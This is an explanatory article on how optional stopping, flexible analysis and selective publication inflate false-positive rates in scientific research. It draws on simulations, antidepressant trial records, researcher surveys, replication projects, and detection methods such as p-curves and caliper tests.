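The idea first came up in connection with extrasensory perception, when the mathematician William Feller discussed in 1940 whether some striking results in card-guessing experiments might have arisen because the experimenters stopped at favourable moments. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, cited Feller's article and generalised the point. He imagined an unscrupulous experimenter who wants an unwary statistician to reject a true null hypothesis, and so keeps sampling until the total crosses the threshold for significance. Robbins added that this can happen without dishonesty, since the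 experimenter and the statistician "are often the same person". Two years later the statistician Francis Anscombe discussed the same problem, which later writers call sampling to a foregone conclusion.

To see why success is certain, suppose the researcher tests after 100 tosses, then 10,000, then a million, and so on, multiplying the total by 100 each time. At each new test, 99% of the data are new. The old tosses hardly affect the result, so each test has a nearly independent 5% chance of success. If the tests continue forever, one must eventually succeed. Adding more tests in between can only make success come sooner.

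The exact statement is the law of the iterated logarithm. Let S be the number of heads minus the number of tails after n tosses of a fair coin, which has a standard deviation of √n. Under this law, S keeps coming close to √(2n log log n), where log is the natural logarithm, and in the long run exceeds it by no more than a tiny fraction. *Mathematical Foundations of Probability Theory* (2018) credits Khinchin and Lévy with the result for two-valued outcomes such as coin tosses, and Kolmogorov and Cantelli with the general case. A significance test sets its threshold at a fixed multiple of √n, such as 1.96√n. Since √(2 log log n) grows without limit, S will cross any such threshold infinitely often. *The multiply iterated law of the iterated logarithm* (2026) explains the extra factor, which the test's threshold lacks, as the allowance needed when watching for a bias across infinitely many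 timescales.

But √(2 log log n) grows very slowly. After a million tosses it is only 2.3. Robbins used the example of a cutoff of 3.09, which a single one-sided test would cross by chance once in a thousand times, and √(2 log log n) reaches that value at about 10^51 tosses. Some experimenters will cross the cutoff much sooner by luck, but nobody can count on it. The error rate at the 5% level also grows slowly. Going from one test to ten adds 14 percentage points, and going from ten to a hundred adds another 18 but takes ten times as much data.

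The average number of tosses needed to reach the 5% level by optional stopping is infinite. A theorem of Abraham Wald, the founder of sequential analysis, implies that if this average were finite, it would equal the average value of S² at stopping. But the experimenter stops only when S² is at least 1.96², or 3.84, times the number of tosses, so the average of S² would also have to be at least 3.84 times the average number of tosses, which is a contradiction. Running fresh studies until one reaches the 5% level also succeeds with certainty, but it takes 20 studies on average.

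The statistician I. J. Good liked to tease followers of Fisher with this result. In a passage that Mayo (2013) quotes in *Who is allowed to cheat?*, he joked that they could cheat by inventing a flight to catch when the data look good, as a winning gambler might make an excuse to go home. Mayo replied that the cheating lies in reporting the p-value as though the sample size had been fixed, which Fisher's followers forbid. She added that a Bayesian, who updates the probability of a hypothesis on the data alone, may be the one allowed to cheat. The two agreed that a p-value of 0.04 is a 4% event under the null hypothesis if the sample size was fixed in advance at 169 observations, but is unsurprising if the researcher would have kept sampling until it appeared.

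## Choices within a single study

A researcher who wants a small p-value doesn't need to run twenty experiments, because one experiment usually allows many analyses and each has its own p-value. Suppose a trial of a useless blood-pressure drug ends with p = 0.30. The researcher can still:

- test another outcome, such as diastolic instead of systolic pressure;
- exclude patients who missed doses or had extreme readings;
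- adjust for a covariate (another measured characteristic, such as age or weight);
- test men, women or older patients separately;
- drop one of the doses, or combine two of them.

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) calls such choices "researcher degrees of freedom." Researchers can still make them after seeing the data, and often no option is clearly right. In about 30 articles from one psychology journal, most researchers discarded some reaction times for being too fast, but they used different rules. Some dropped the fastest 2.5%, and others dropped times below a cutoff of 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. A researcher can justify any of these rules, and so can choose whichever gives the better result.

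Each additional choice also multiplies the number of possible analyses. Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, listed ten steps in the analysis of a single brain-imaging experiment, each with two to four options that researchers use in practice. Combining these options gave 6,912 analyses of data from the same 13 people. Many comparisons were significant under some of these analyses but not others.

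### Why ten analyses are worth fewer than ten studies

Much of the same chance variation affects every analysis of a data set. Suppose the trial measures systolic and diastolic pressure, and the drug affects neither. Each test has a 5% chance of being significant. The chance that at least one is significant is 5% + 5% minus the chance that both are, because the sum counts those cases twice.

With two separate studies, both are significant in 0.05² = 0.25% of cases, so at least one is significant in 5% + 5% − 0.25% = 9.75%. Within one trial, people with high systolic pressure tend to have high diastolic pressure too, so if chance puts healthier patients in the treated group, both outcomes will make the drug look good. Both results are therefore significant together more often, and fewer trials have only one significant result. The table shows the effect for different correlations, where 0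 means the two outcomes are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly.

| Correlation between outcomes | Both significant | At least one significant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.8 | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.9 | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

A correlation of 0.5 between the two outcomes barely lowers the chance of a significant result, and the researcher can make up the loss by also testing their average. If each outcome has z = 1.8 (p = 0.07), the average has z = 2.08 (p = 0.04), because averaging cancels some of the noise. Adding this third test raises the chance of a significant result to about 9.7%, almost the same as with two new studies.

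The journalist John Bohannon ran a real trial for a hoax study that "found" that chocolate helps people lose weight. He took 18 measurements from 15 people and calculated a 60% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95^18). This calculation assumes that the measurements are independent, but weight, cholesterol and well-being in the same people are probably correlated, so the chance from 18 tests was probably lower. Gelman, in *John Bohannon's chocolate-and-weight-loss hoax study actually understates the problems*, thinks that 60% is too low because researchers can also look at subgroups and at interactions (whether an effect differs between groups), so 18 measurements allow many more than 18 tests.

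In a test of fit, analyses of the same data are correlated and tend to reject a false theory together, which gives the reader some protection when a study reports only the best p-value. Choosing how to classify doubtful observations, such as Mendel's ambiguous peas, is more dangerous because it changes the counts.

### Four choices and a song

Simmons and his co-authors simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect, starting with 20 people in each group. They gave an imaginary researcher four choices and recorded how often at least one of the available tests was significant. The last column, added here, shows how many fresh studies would give the same chance of at least one significant result.

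| What the researcher can choose | At least one p below 0.05 | Equivalent fresh studies |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two outcomes (correlation 0.5), or their average | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6 |
| Whether to adjust for gender, or to report a difference in effect between men and women | 11.7% | 2.4 |
| Any two of three conditions, or the trend across all three | 12.6% | 2.6 |
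| The first two choices together | 14.4% | 3.0 |
| The first three together | 30.9% | 7.2 |
| All four | 60.7% | 18 |

The combined rate is much higher than the sum of the separate effects. Compared with a single planned test, the four choices add 4.5, 2.7, 6.7 and 7.6 percentage points. If the researcher tried them one at a time, returning to the original analysis in between, the total could not exceed 26.5%, which is the planned test's 5% plus the four increases. The combined rate exceeds that limit because the researcher can also make several choices at once, for instance by testing the second outcome in the larger sample, adjusted for gender, with the middle condition left out. Three outcome measures, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four comparisons make 72 combinations. These overlap so much that they give only about the same chance of a false positive as 18 new studies,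 but even at the stricter 1% level, 21.5% of the experiments gave a significant result.

Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) objects that using all four choices in every study is p-hacking on a massive scale, and that readers should not take 61% as the result of a little flexibility. This is a fair criticism of how people use the number. A researcher who makes only one of these choices has a false-positive rate of about 8% to 13%, and the simulation doesn't measure how many researchers use more than one.

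Simmons and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in real experiments. In one, 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, and then gave their dates of birth and their fathers' ages. After adjustment for father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles were 20.1 years old on average and the others 21.5 (p = 0.040), which would mean that the song had made its listeners almost a year and a half younger.

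A song can't change someone's date of birth, so the null hypothesis was certainly true. The report contained no false numbers, but it left out most of what the researchers had done:

- They tested 34 students, not 20. The others heard a third song, "Hot Potato" by the Wiggles, and the report omitted that condition.
- They analysed the data after about every ten students and had not decided in advance when to stop.
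- They asked many other questions, including how old the students felt, their mothers' ages, their political orientation and the square root of 100. Several of the answers could have served as an outcome or a covariate.
- Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference shrank from 1.4 years to 0.9 and p rose to 0.33.

An earlier experiment by the same team had found that students felt older after hearing "Hot Potato" than after the instrumental track (p = 0.033). In the Beatles experiment, the students who heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" also felt older, though not significantly. The short report omitted this result too. It presented the two experiments as supporting each other, even though they used different songs and outcomes.

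### Which choices raise the error rate most

In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated twelve p-hacking strategies on data with no real effect, running each combination of settings 30,000 times. The table gives approximate false-positive rates for some of them. A single planned test would have a rate of 5%.

| Strategy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Choosing among ten uncorrelated outcomes | 40% |
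| Trying twelve methods of excluding outliers | almost 30% |
| Trying logarithms, reciprocals and square roots of a variable | over 25% |
| Testing the whole sample, then each half of it (such as men and women) | just over 10% |
| Trying several ways to split a continuous variable into categories | 10% |
| Switching between the usual test and its standard alternatives | 7.5% |
| Rounding p-values just under 0.051 down to 0.05 | 5.1% |

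These differences depend mostly on how many tests the researcher runs and how much the data change from one test to the next. Switching to another standard test doesn't change the data, so the new p-value is usually close to the old one. Switching to a new outcome replaces every measurement the test compares, so the p-value can change a lot. The highest rates therefore come from choosing among many outcomes or predictors, dividing the sample by several characteristics, removing one question after another from a questionnaire, and checking the results after every participant.

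Comparing several treatments with one control group inflates the false-positive rate less than choosing among outcomes, because every comparison uses the same control group. Covariates matter more when they are correlated with the outcome, and methods of filling in missing values matter more when many values are missing. The rates also depend on how far Stefan and Schönbrodt thought a researcher would plausibly go. Subgroup analysis, for example, would rank much higher if the researcher tried five ways of dividing the sample instead of one.

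Larger samples rarely helped, as we would expect when no effect exists. Increasing the sample from 30 observations to 300 reduced the error rate from transforming variables by only about five percentage points, and it did not change the error rate from subgroup analyses.

Stefan and Schönbrodt also simulated researchers who try a new strategy when the last one fails. In one sequence, excluding outliers came last and added 3.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate, compared with 10 when used alone. This seems to be the opposite of what Simmons and colleagues found, which was that combining strategies raised the rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. The results probably differ because Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulated researchers tried their strategies in turn, whereas the earlier simulation combined every choice with every other. The false-positive rate therefore depends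 on the order and thoroughness of the search as well as the number of strategies.

### One analysis, chosen after seeing the data

In all these simulations, the researcher runs several tests and reports only some of them. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that a researcher who runs only one test can have the same problem.

Suppose a researcher thinks that the useless drug may work in only one sex, and the trial has equal numbers of men and women. The average difference between treated and untreated patients is larger among the men, so the researcher tests the men and reports the result. The researcher runs only one test, but would have tested the women instead if they had shown the larger difference. The reported test is therefore significant whenever at least one of the two possible tests would have been, which happens 9.75% of the time, the same rate as if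 the researcher had deliberately run both tests and hidden the worse one.

Gelman and Loken distinguish this from fishing, where the researcher runs many tests and picks the best result. They think most researchers don't fish. Researchers start with a broad theory, look at the data, and do the analysis that seems sensible, without noticing that different data would have made another analysis seem just as sensible.

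Gelman and Loken's main example is a 2013 paper by the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy's theory would also have fitted a result for red alone, for pink alone, or for only one of their two samples. They counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), the version of Gelman and Loken's paper published in American Scientist, contrasts these choices with those in a study of fertility and voting from the same year and journal. Both teams found significant results, but the voting study compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and reported a difference between single and married women instead of an overall effect.

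Tracy and Beall replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and objected to the suggestion that they had tried many analyses and kept the best. We can in principle count the tests a researcher ran, but it is hard to see how we could count the tests the researcher might have run if the data had been different.

Gelman and Loken point out that a p-value is a statement about data that nobody collected, so we can't calculate it without knowing how the researcher would have analysed the other possible data sets. This is their defence of criticising researchers for what they would have done, which they admit "might seem unfair". With optional stopping, the p-value also depends on whether the researcher would have continued after a different result.

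They also doubt that researchers would have done the same analysis whatever the data. Researchers who had fixed their plan in advance could have registered it publicly, similar studies make different choices, and the theories are usually broad enough to fit several patterns. Tracy and Beall's case also offers some direct evidence. Gelman (2014) quotes their account of a follow-up study that failed to find the effect. Tracy and Beall then hypothesized that the effect depends on the weather, and found support for this in another study. They reported all of this openly, but different data had led them to a different analysis.

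This reply shows that hypothetical choices matter, but not how much. The error rate can't be higher than if the researcher had run every analysis that might have seemed sensible and reported the best. It can be as low as 5%, because some choices that depend on the data don't raise it. For example, a researcher might decide whether to test men or women by looking at how much the readings vary, before finding out who took the drug. That choice favours neither a large difference nor a small one, so Gelman's statement that analyses contingent on the data invalidate p-values is a little too sweeping.

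*An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) describes a researcher who transforms a variable because it is skewed in this sample. In a sample without the skew, the researcher would leave the variable alone, so there are two possible tests. Here too, the extra possible test raises the error rate only if the decision to transform tends to go along with a significant result.

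Rubin (2026) makes a more general objection in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*. A type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. Rubin accepts that p-hacking makes these errors more common in an approach that judges the whole testing procedure, but denies that it does so in what he calls formal inference. A test of diastolic pressure does wrongly reject its own null hypothesis 5% of the time, however many other outcomes the researcher tests. But a reader who sees whichever outcome was significant needs to know how often a useless drug would produce such a report. With two outcomes correlated at 0.5, it would do so 9.1% of the time.

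### Many teams, one data set

Several research groups have measured flexibility in analysis directly by giving many teams the same data and question. Kowall, Ahrenfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, recruited 16 groups of analysts, mostly in Germany, to study whether marital status influences the incidence of heart disease and stroke. They told the groups to compare people who had never married with married people living with their partners. The data came from a large survey of older Europeans, repeated about every two years.

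The groups' estimates of the relative risk ranged from 0.72 to 1.31, where a number above 1 means more disease among the never-married. One group found a statistically significant 31% increase in risk (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.55), while another found a statistically significant 11% decrease in odds (0.83 to 0.95).

Most of this spread came from the choice between following people over time and comparing them at a single point in time. The ten groups that followed people to see who became ill got estimates from 0.95 to 1.31. The other six relied at least partly on comparisons at a single point and got estimates from 0.72 to 1.02. When Kowall and colleagues did both kinds of analysis with the same definitions and adjustments, they got 1.10 by following people over time and 0.76 by comparing them at a single point. They suggest that never-married men are more likely to die after a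 heart attack, so a survey of survivors undercounts their heart attacks.

The two kinds of analysis therefore answer different questions, so the overall range exaggerates how much equally good answers to one question differ. Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, note that critics made a similar complaint about the study that popularised this method. In that study, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Some teams apparently looked for a simple association, while others tried to isolate racial bias.

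Teams can also agree fairly well. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 teams analysed the same recordings of brain activity, made by shining light through the scalp. At least 80% of the teams reached the same verdict on five of seven hypotheses about the participants as a group. Only 58% found support for one of the other two, although earlier research strongly supported it.

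These studies show what a researcher could choose from, but not how often researchers choose an analysis because of its result. Kowall and colleagues assume that the analysts in the marriage study had no incentive to p-hack, because they hadn't picked the topic and would become co-authors whatever they found. Each group submitted one main analysis, whereas a researcher with a theory to defend could run all 16 and report only the one with the best p-value.

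Such a researcher wouldn't need the large differences between types of study. Kowall and colleagues also kept the type of study, the adjustments and the statistical model the same, and varied only the definition of disease and whether to exclude people whose marital status changed. The ten estimates ranged from 1.10 to 1.23, and the team reasonably describes the influence of these choices as small. But four of the ten were significant at the 5% level.

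## How common selective reporting is in published research

To measure how often researchers report results selectively, we need a list of their studies that doesn't depend on what they published. Such lists are rare. The best come from regulators and funding programmes, which record studies before anyone knows the results.

### Antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues used these records to identify 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, then looked for each trial in the medical journals. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) did the same for 30 trials of four newer drugs, in a follow-up with the same main title. The table counts a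 trial as positive if the FDA judged it positive. The effect sizes are differences between drug and placebo, measured in standard deviations.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive trials | 38 | 15 |
| Published as positive | 37 | 15 |
| Negative or questionable trials | 36 | 15 |
| Published as such | 3 | 7 |
| Published as if positive | 11 | 2 |
| Not published | 22 | 6 |
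| Effect size in the FDA's records | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Of the 51 published trials of the older antidepressants, 48 (94%) looked successful, but in the FDA's records 38 of 74 trials (51%) were successful. The drugs still did better than placebo in the complete data, so selection exaggerated a real effect rather than creating a false one. The exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%, depending on the drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the share of trials with unpublished results ranged from none for fluoxetine to 67% for bupropion.

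Many of the failures were probably due to bad luck. The median trial of an older drug had about 148 patients. With 74 on the drug and 74 on placebo, a trial has 47% power to detect an effect of 0.31, so about half the honestly run trials of a drug that works this well would fail to detect the effect.

Among the newer drugs, vilazodone is the closest case to repeating an experiment and reporting only the best results. Its developers ran seven trials and published the two positive ones but none of the five negative ones. The effect size was 0.28 in the journals but 0.16 in the FDA's records. If the drug did nothing, two or more of seven trials would significantly favour it only about 1% of the time, so the full set of trials suggests a weak drug more than a useless one. But a reader who knew of only the two published trials would have put the probability of getting both results by chance below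 one in a thousand.

Two negative trials of another newer drug, desvenlafaxine, were published only as a joint analysis. That analysis didn't use the primary method of handling patients who dropped out, and its result was significant. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the results from the primary method, they got p = 0.27.

Reporting has improved. In the follow-up, which classified the older trials slightly differently, companies had openly reported 11% of negative trials of the older drugs and 47% of those of the newer ones. For the two drugs approved in 2013, they openly reported every trial. Turner and colleagues think new rules on registering trials and posting results played a major role, but that lawsuits and publicity alone might have been enough. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the newer drugs had only 15 negative trials.

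### Who leaves the results out

The 2008 comparison couldn't show whether companies had withheld the failures or journals had rejected them. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, could distinguish between the two. They traced 221 survey experiments that an American programme had run for social scientists on representative samples of adults between 2002 and 2012. The programme had reviewed every proposal in advance and required adequate power, so poor quality alone doesn't explain why some experiments went unpublished.

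The researchers published about 60% of the experiments with strong results, which supported most of their hypotheses, 50% of those with mixed results, and 20% of those with null results, which supported few or none. This difference arose almost entirely before they submitted anything to a journal. They never wrote up 65% of the null results, but they wrote up nearly all the strong ones. They published about 57% of the null results they wrote up and roughly 63% of the strong results they wrote up.

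Franco and colleagues also received 26 detailed emails from researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen had given up because they believed nobody would publish it, and nine had moved on to other projects. The remaining two had later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. This is very similar to what the coin experimenter does when he discards a bad run and publishes the next one. We can't tell from two cases how common this is, but finding two among only 26 emails is notable.

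Researchers can also report selectively within a study, which comparisons of whole studies with publications miss. *Hidden* (Siddique, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 67 clinical trials in five leading medical journals. The articles reported only 58% of the outcomes that the researchers had specified in advance, and added an average of 5.3 others without disclosure. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the results, but five extra outcomes give a researcher more chances to find a significant one.

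### What researchers admit

Most research has no complete list of studies to check against, so the main alternative is to ask researchers what they did. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published the best-known such survey in 2012. They wrote to 5,964 academic psychologists at American universities and got 2,155 responses. They told some respondents that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by an algorithm. The table shows the share who admitted to each practice at least once.

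| Practice | Ordinary survey | With the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's outcome measures | 63% | 67% |
| Deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance | 56% | 58% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 46% | 50% |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing the effect on the results | 38% | 43% |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 28% | 27% |
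| Stopping early because the desired result had appeared | 16% | 23% |

Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, argue that these figures greatly exaggerate the problem. Some of the survey questions, they say, cover innocent behaviour. A careful researcher who runs dozens of side analyses can't publish them all, so has to admit to not reporting every measure. Researchers were also asked whether they had ever done something, and their answers are little evidence of how often they do it.

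In a survey with more specific questions, 1,138 German psychologists also estimated the percentage of their published findings in which they had used each practice. 47% admitted that they had at least once claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, but the estimated share of findings affected was 10%. For rounding p-values down, the figures were 22% and 3.9%. On average, the share of researchers who admitted a practice was about five times the estimated share of findings it affected.

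Fiedler and Schwarz are right that a reader of one paper needs the second figure. John and her colleagues found some evidence for this in a smaller survey that asked about frequency, where 64% of those who admitted a practice chose "once or twice" and only 10% chose "frequently". But the German figures may be too low, because a question about collecting more data "in order to render non-significant results significant" rules out innocent cases but also asks people to confess a motive. Several practices can also affect the same finding, so the share with at least one problem is higher than the share for any single practice. Replication Index's *The Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices in Social Psychology* (2021) objects that both surveys rely on self-reports, and that people who use the practices heavily may not take part.

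Newer surveys cover many more fields. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries. Each was asked about nine of 25 questionable research practices, and about nine in ten admitted using at least one in recent publications. That figure covers more than selective reporting. The most common admissions in Denmark were citing one's own work too much (64%) and citing papers without reading them (59%), neither of which changes a p-value.

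Schneider and colleagues estimate that the practices were about a third as prevalent as the share of researchers admitting them would suggest. Their method probably understates this gap, because respondents used a seven-point scale from "in no recent publications" to "in all recent publications", and the lowest answer above zero counts as one sixth of all publications. Someone who used a practice in one of thirty papers would therefore count as having used it in at least five.

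Entradas, Feng and Carneiro e Sousa (2026) surveyed 1,573 researchers at Portuguese universities for *The 'shades of grey' in research integrity*. The researchers admitted to a median of four out of twelve practices, but most of the twelve concern citation, authorship or supervision. Only two clearly involve selection: leaving out findings that contradict one's theory, and forming hypotheses after seeing the results.

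In *Why researchers cut corners*, Brooker (2026) examined motives using a late 2024 survey of 3,050 researchers. Those who felt more pressure to publish admitted to more questionable practices, while those committed to scrutinising all claims critically admitted to fewer. Both associations were weak and about equally strong, so pressure to publish is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Repeating published studies

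Replication projects test published findings by repeating the studies and reporting every result. A finding that was significant only because of selective reporting should usually fail to replicate. The Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project repeated 100 psychology studies and got a significant result in the original direction in a little over a third of them.

The largest project since then covers business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The project is part of a programme with 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

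By the main definition, a replication succeeded if it had a p-value below 0.05 and showed the same pattern as the original result. When each paper counts equally, 49% succeeded, 40% found no significant effect and 10% found a significant effect with the opposite pattern. When each claim counts equally, 55% succeeded. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63% in education, but education had only 13 papers and the differences between fields could easily be chance. Tim Parker, a biologist who did not take part, told The New York Times (2026) that the low overall rate was in line with earlier, smaller studies.

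The replication success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate comes from pooling the original study with the replication and testing whether the combined effect is significant. This works badly if the original was a selected result, because the selection carries over into the pooled estimate. The lowest rate comes from requiring the original effect to lie within the replication's confidence interval, so a replication can fail even if it finds a larger effect than the original.

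The replications also found smaller effects than the original studies for 80% of the papers. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

### How much of the failure selection explains

Selection is a good explanation for such consistent shrinkage, but probably not the only one. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project chose only positive results to repeat. But this choice excluded few results, since Tyner and colleagues estimate that 90% of all reported results in a sample of 200 papers were significant. If researchers had reported everything and 90% of their tests had been significant because of high power, the significant estimates would have been only slightly too large, as in the larger blood-pressure trial described earlier. The median effect fell by more than half in the replications, so if selection caused most of the shrinkage, most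 of the selection must have happened before publication.

But selecting only significant results doesn't seem enough to do this alone. The median original study had 206 participants. If the true correlation is 0.10, studies of that size have 30% power, and their significant results in the right direction average 0.18, about halfway from 0.10 to the reported 0.25. This estimate is rough because the median correlation and the median sample size may not come from similar studies, and smaller studies exaggerate more. Reporting the best of several analyses would also widen the gap. In the antidepressant trials, where we can measure the effect of selection directly, including all the data reduced the effect size by only about a quarter.

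Leaving failed studies unpublished would, by itself, fill journals with false theories only if researchers tested a great many of them. Suppose a true theory gives a significant result half the time and a false one 5% of the time. Researchers would have to test ten false theories for every true one before half of the published successes were false. Flexible analysis greatly reduces that number. With the first three choices in Simmons and colleagues' simulation, a false theory gives a significant result 31% of the time. If a true theory then does so 80% of the time, half of the published successes would be false with fewer than three false theories tested for every true one.

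Many original claims may be true even though the replications failed. Tyner and colleagues report a median power of 99.6%, but this is the power to detect the effect that the original study reported. If selection inflated that effect, the real power was lower. A study with 545 participants, the median for the replications, has only about 65% power to detect a correlation of 0.10. If every original claim were true and every true correlation were 0.10, about 35% of replications of that size would still fail. This is the best argument for blaming the failures on low power, but it depends partly on selection, because inflated estimates made the replications look large enough.

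Faulty replications could produce the same pattern. A team that is new to a method may make mistakes, and careless measurement usually pushes an effect towards zero. To reduce this risk, the teams used original materials where they could and had their plans reviewed in advance. Many of the replications also used existing data, such as government statistics, so the teams could not have made mistakes in running an experiment. These replications succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 48% for those that collected new data, which is stronger evidence against this explanation than the precautions are. They could still have been faulty, for example if they used a poor substitute for one of the original measures.

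The last explanation is that the true effects differ between places and times. For example, a replication of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus could use Obama again or the current president, but neither would recreate the original conditions. If such differences were random, replications should find larger effects about as often as smaller ones, but they found smaller ones for 80% of the papers. The original studies may have used conditions that suited the effect, because researchers often try out materials in pilot studies. This is plausible for laboratory experiments, but a researcher who tries several versions and reports the one that works may also just be selecting a lucky result.

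The replications that found the opposite pattern are better evidence for real differences. If an effect doesn't exist, a replication should be significant in the wrong direction only 2.5% of the time. Even if every original claim had been false, we would expect about 4 such papers out of 164, but there were 16. Selection followed by chance can't easily explain that many. Some of these effects may really have reversed in the new setting. Others may have arisen because, as Meehl argued, almost everything is slightly correlated with everything else.

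## Detecting selection from the reported p-values

Most readers can consult only the reported p-values, not a regulator's records or replications. They can't tell from one p-value how it was chosen, but they sometimes can from a large collection, because honest reporting can produce only certain patterns. In tests of fit, selection removes small p-values, which is why Mendel's results look odd. Selection is harder to recognise in tests for an effect, because both selection and real effects add small p-values.

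### Why real effects give very small p-values

A p-curve is the distribution of the p-values from a set of studies, usually only those below 0.05. If there is no effect, the curve is flat, so values near 0.01 are as common as values near 0.04.

A real effect shifts the results away from zero, which increases the frequency of extreme results by a larger factor than that of moderate ones. If the true effect is δ standard errors from zero, it multiplies the frequency of p-values corresponding to z by about ½exp(δz − δ²/2). The ½ is needed because the p-values include results in both directions, and the effect makes only one direction more common. With 50% power, δ is 1.96. The factor is 11.4 at p = 0.01, where z is 2.58, and 4.1 at p = 0.04, where z is 2.05. So values near 0.01 are almost three times as common as values near 0.04. The table gives shares of the significant results only.

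| | p below 0.01 | p from 0.04 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 20% | 20% |
| Real effect, 17% power | 34% | 13% |
| Real effect, 50% power | 54% | 7% |
| Real effect, 80% power | 74% | 3% |

Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, who also ran the Beatles experiment, turned this into a test in 2014. They discard every result above 0.05, because a reader can't know how many of those are missing, and check whether the rest are evenly spread. If five studies all report p = 0.01, dividing by 0.05 gives 0.2 for each. With no effect, these rescaled values would be uniform between 0 and 1. A value of 0.2 corresponds to −0.84 on the normal curve. Adding the five and dividing by √5 gives −1.88, and the probability of a value that low or lower is 0.03. For five results at 0.04, the probability would be 0.97.

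This test has an advantage: leaving non-significant studies unpublished doesn't change the shape of the curve below 0.05. But a falling curve shows at most that some association is real, not that the theory about it is right. The test's inventors write on their blog, Data Colada, that distinguishing causal from correlational findings requires an expert.

### Too many successes

If a paper reports five studies, each with 50% power, all five would be significant only 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of the time, even if the theory were true. When all five are significant, the researcher may have left out some failures or turned them into successes. With 80% power, the probability is 33%, so five successes are no reason for suspicion. It is also unfair to search for perfect papers and then apply this test to them, because about three in every hundred honest sets of five studies with 50% power will be perfect by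 luck.

An excess-significance test makes this comparison for any number of studies. A study's true power is unknown, so the test has to use an estimate, often based on published effect sizes. Selection inflates those effect sizes, which makes the estimated power too high and the test less likely to detect selection.

Comparing the number of successful trials with the number expected can still reveal selection, as the older antidepressants show. Their average effect size in the journals was 0.41, and a trial of the median size has about 70% power to detect an effect that large. If we treat every trial as having the median size, about 36 of the 51 published trials should have looked successful, but 48 did. That would happen by chance about 3 times in 100,000. A reader without the FDA's records could have worked out that something was wrong.

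The size of an excess of significant results doesn't reveal its cause. *Do methods matter in the meta-analysis of partial correlation coefficients?* (2026) covers 172 meta-analyses, in which 37.4% of results should have been significant given their estimated power, but the actual share was 4.5 percentage points higher. Researchers could have produced this excess by turning about 7% of their non-significant results into significant ones, or by leaving about 17% of them unpublished.

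Simonsohn (2014), in *P-curve vs. Excessive Significance Test*, called the inferences from the excess-significance test "pointless" and those from the p-curve "critically important". That is too harsh, because the excess-significance test is better for judging how much selection there was, and so how far the published effects may be inflated. But the p-curve addresses a more useful question. Most readers already suspect that a field leaves out some failures, and they want to know whether there is still evidence of an effect after allowing for that.

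### Counting results close to 0.05

A caliper test compares the number of results just above the significance cutoff with the number just below it. The cutoff doesn't affect the data, so without selective reporting there should be about as many p-values of 0.049 as of 0.051. Researchers usually count z-values instead, which can make results look selected when they aren't. If every study has 80% power, the z-values centre on 2.8, so 54% of those within 0.2 of the 1.96 cutoff would be significant even without selection.

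In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) compared the number of p-values in two significant ranges, 0.04 to 0.045 and 0.045 to 0.05. Neither real effects nor missing non-significant studies can cause a rise from the first range to the second, but researchers can cause one by pushing results just past the cutoff. Head and colleagues used software to extract p-values from open-access papers in the PubMed database and sampled one per paper.

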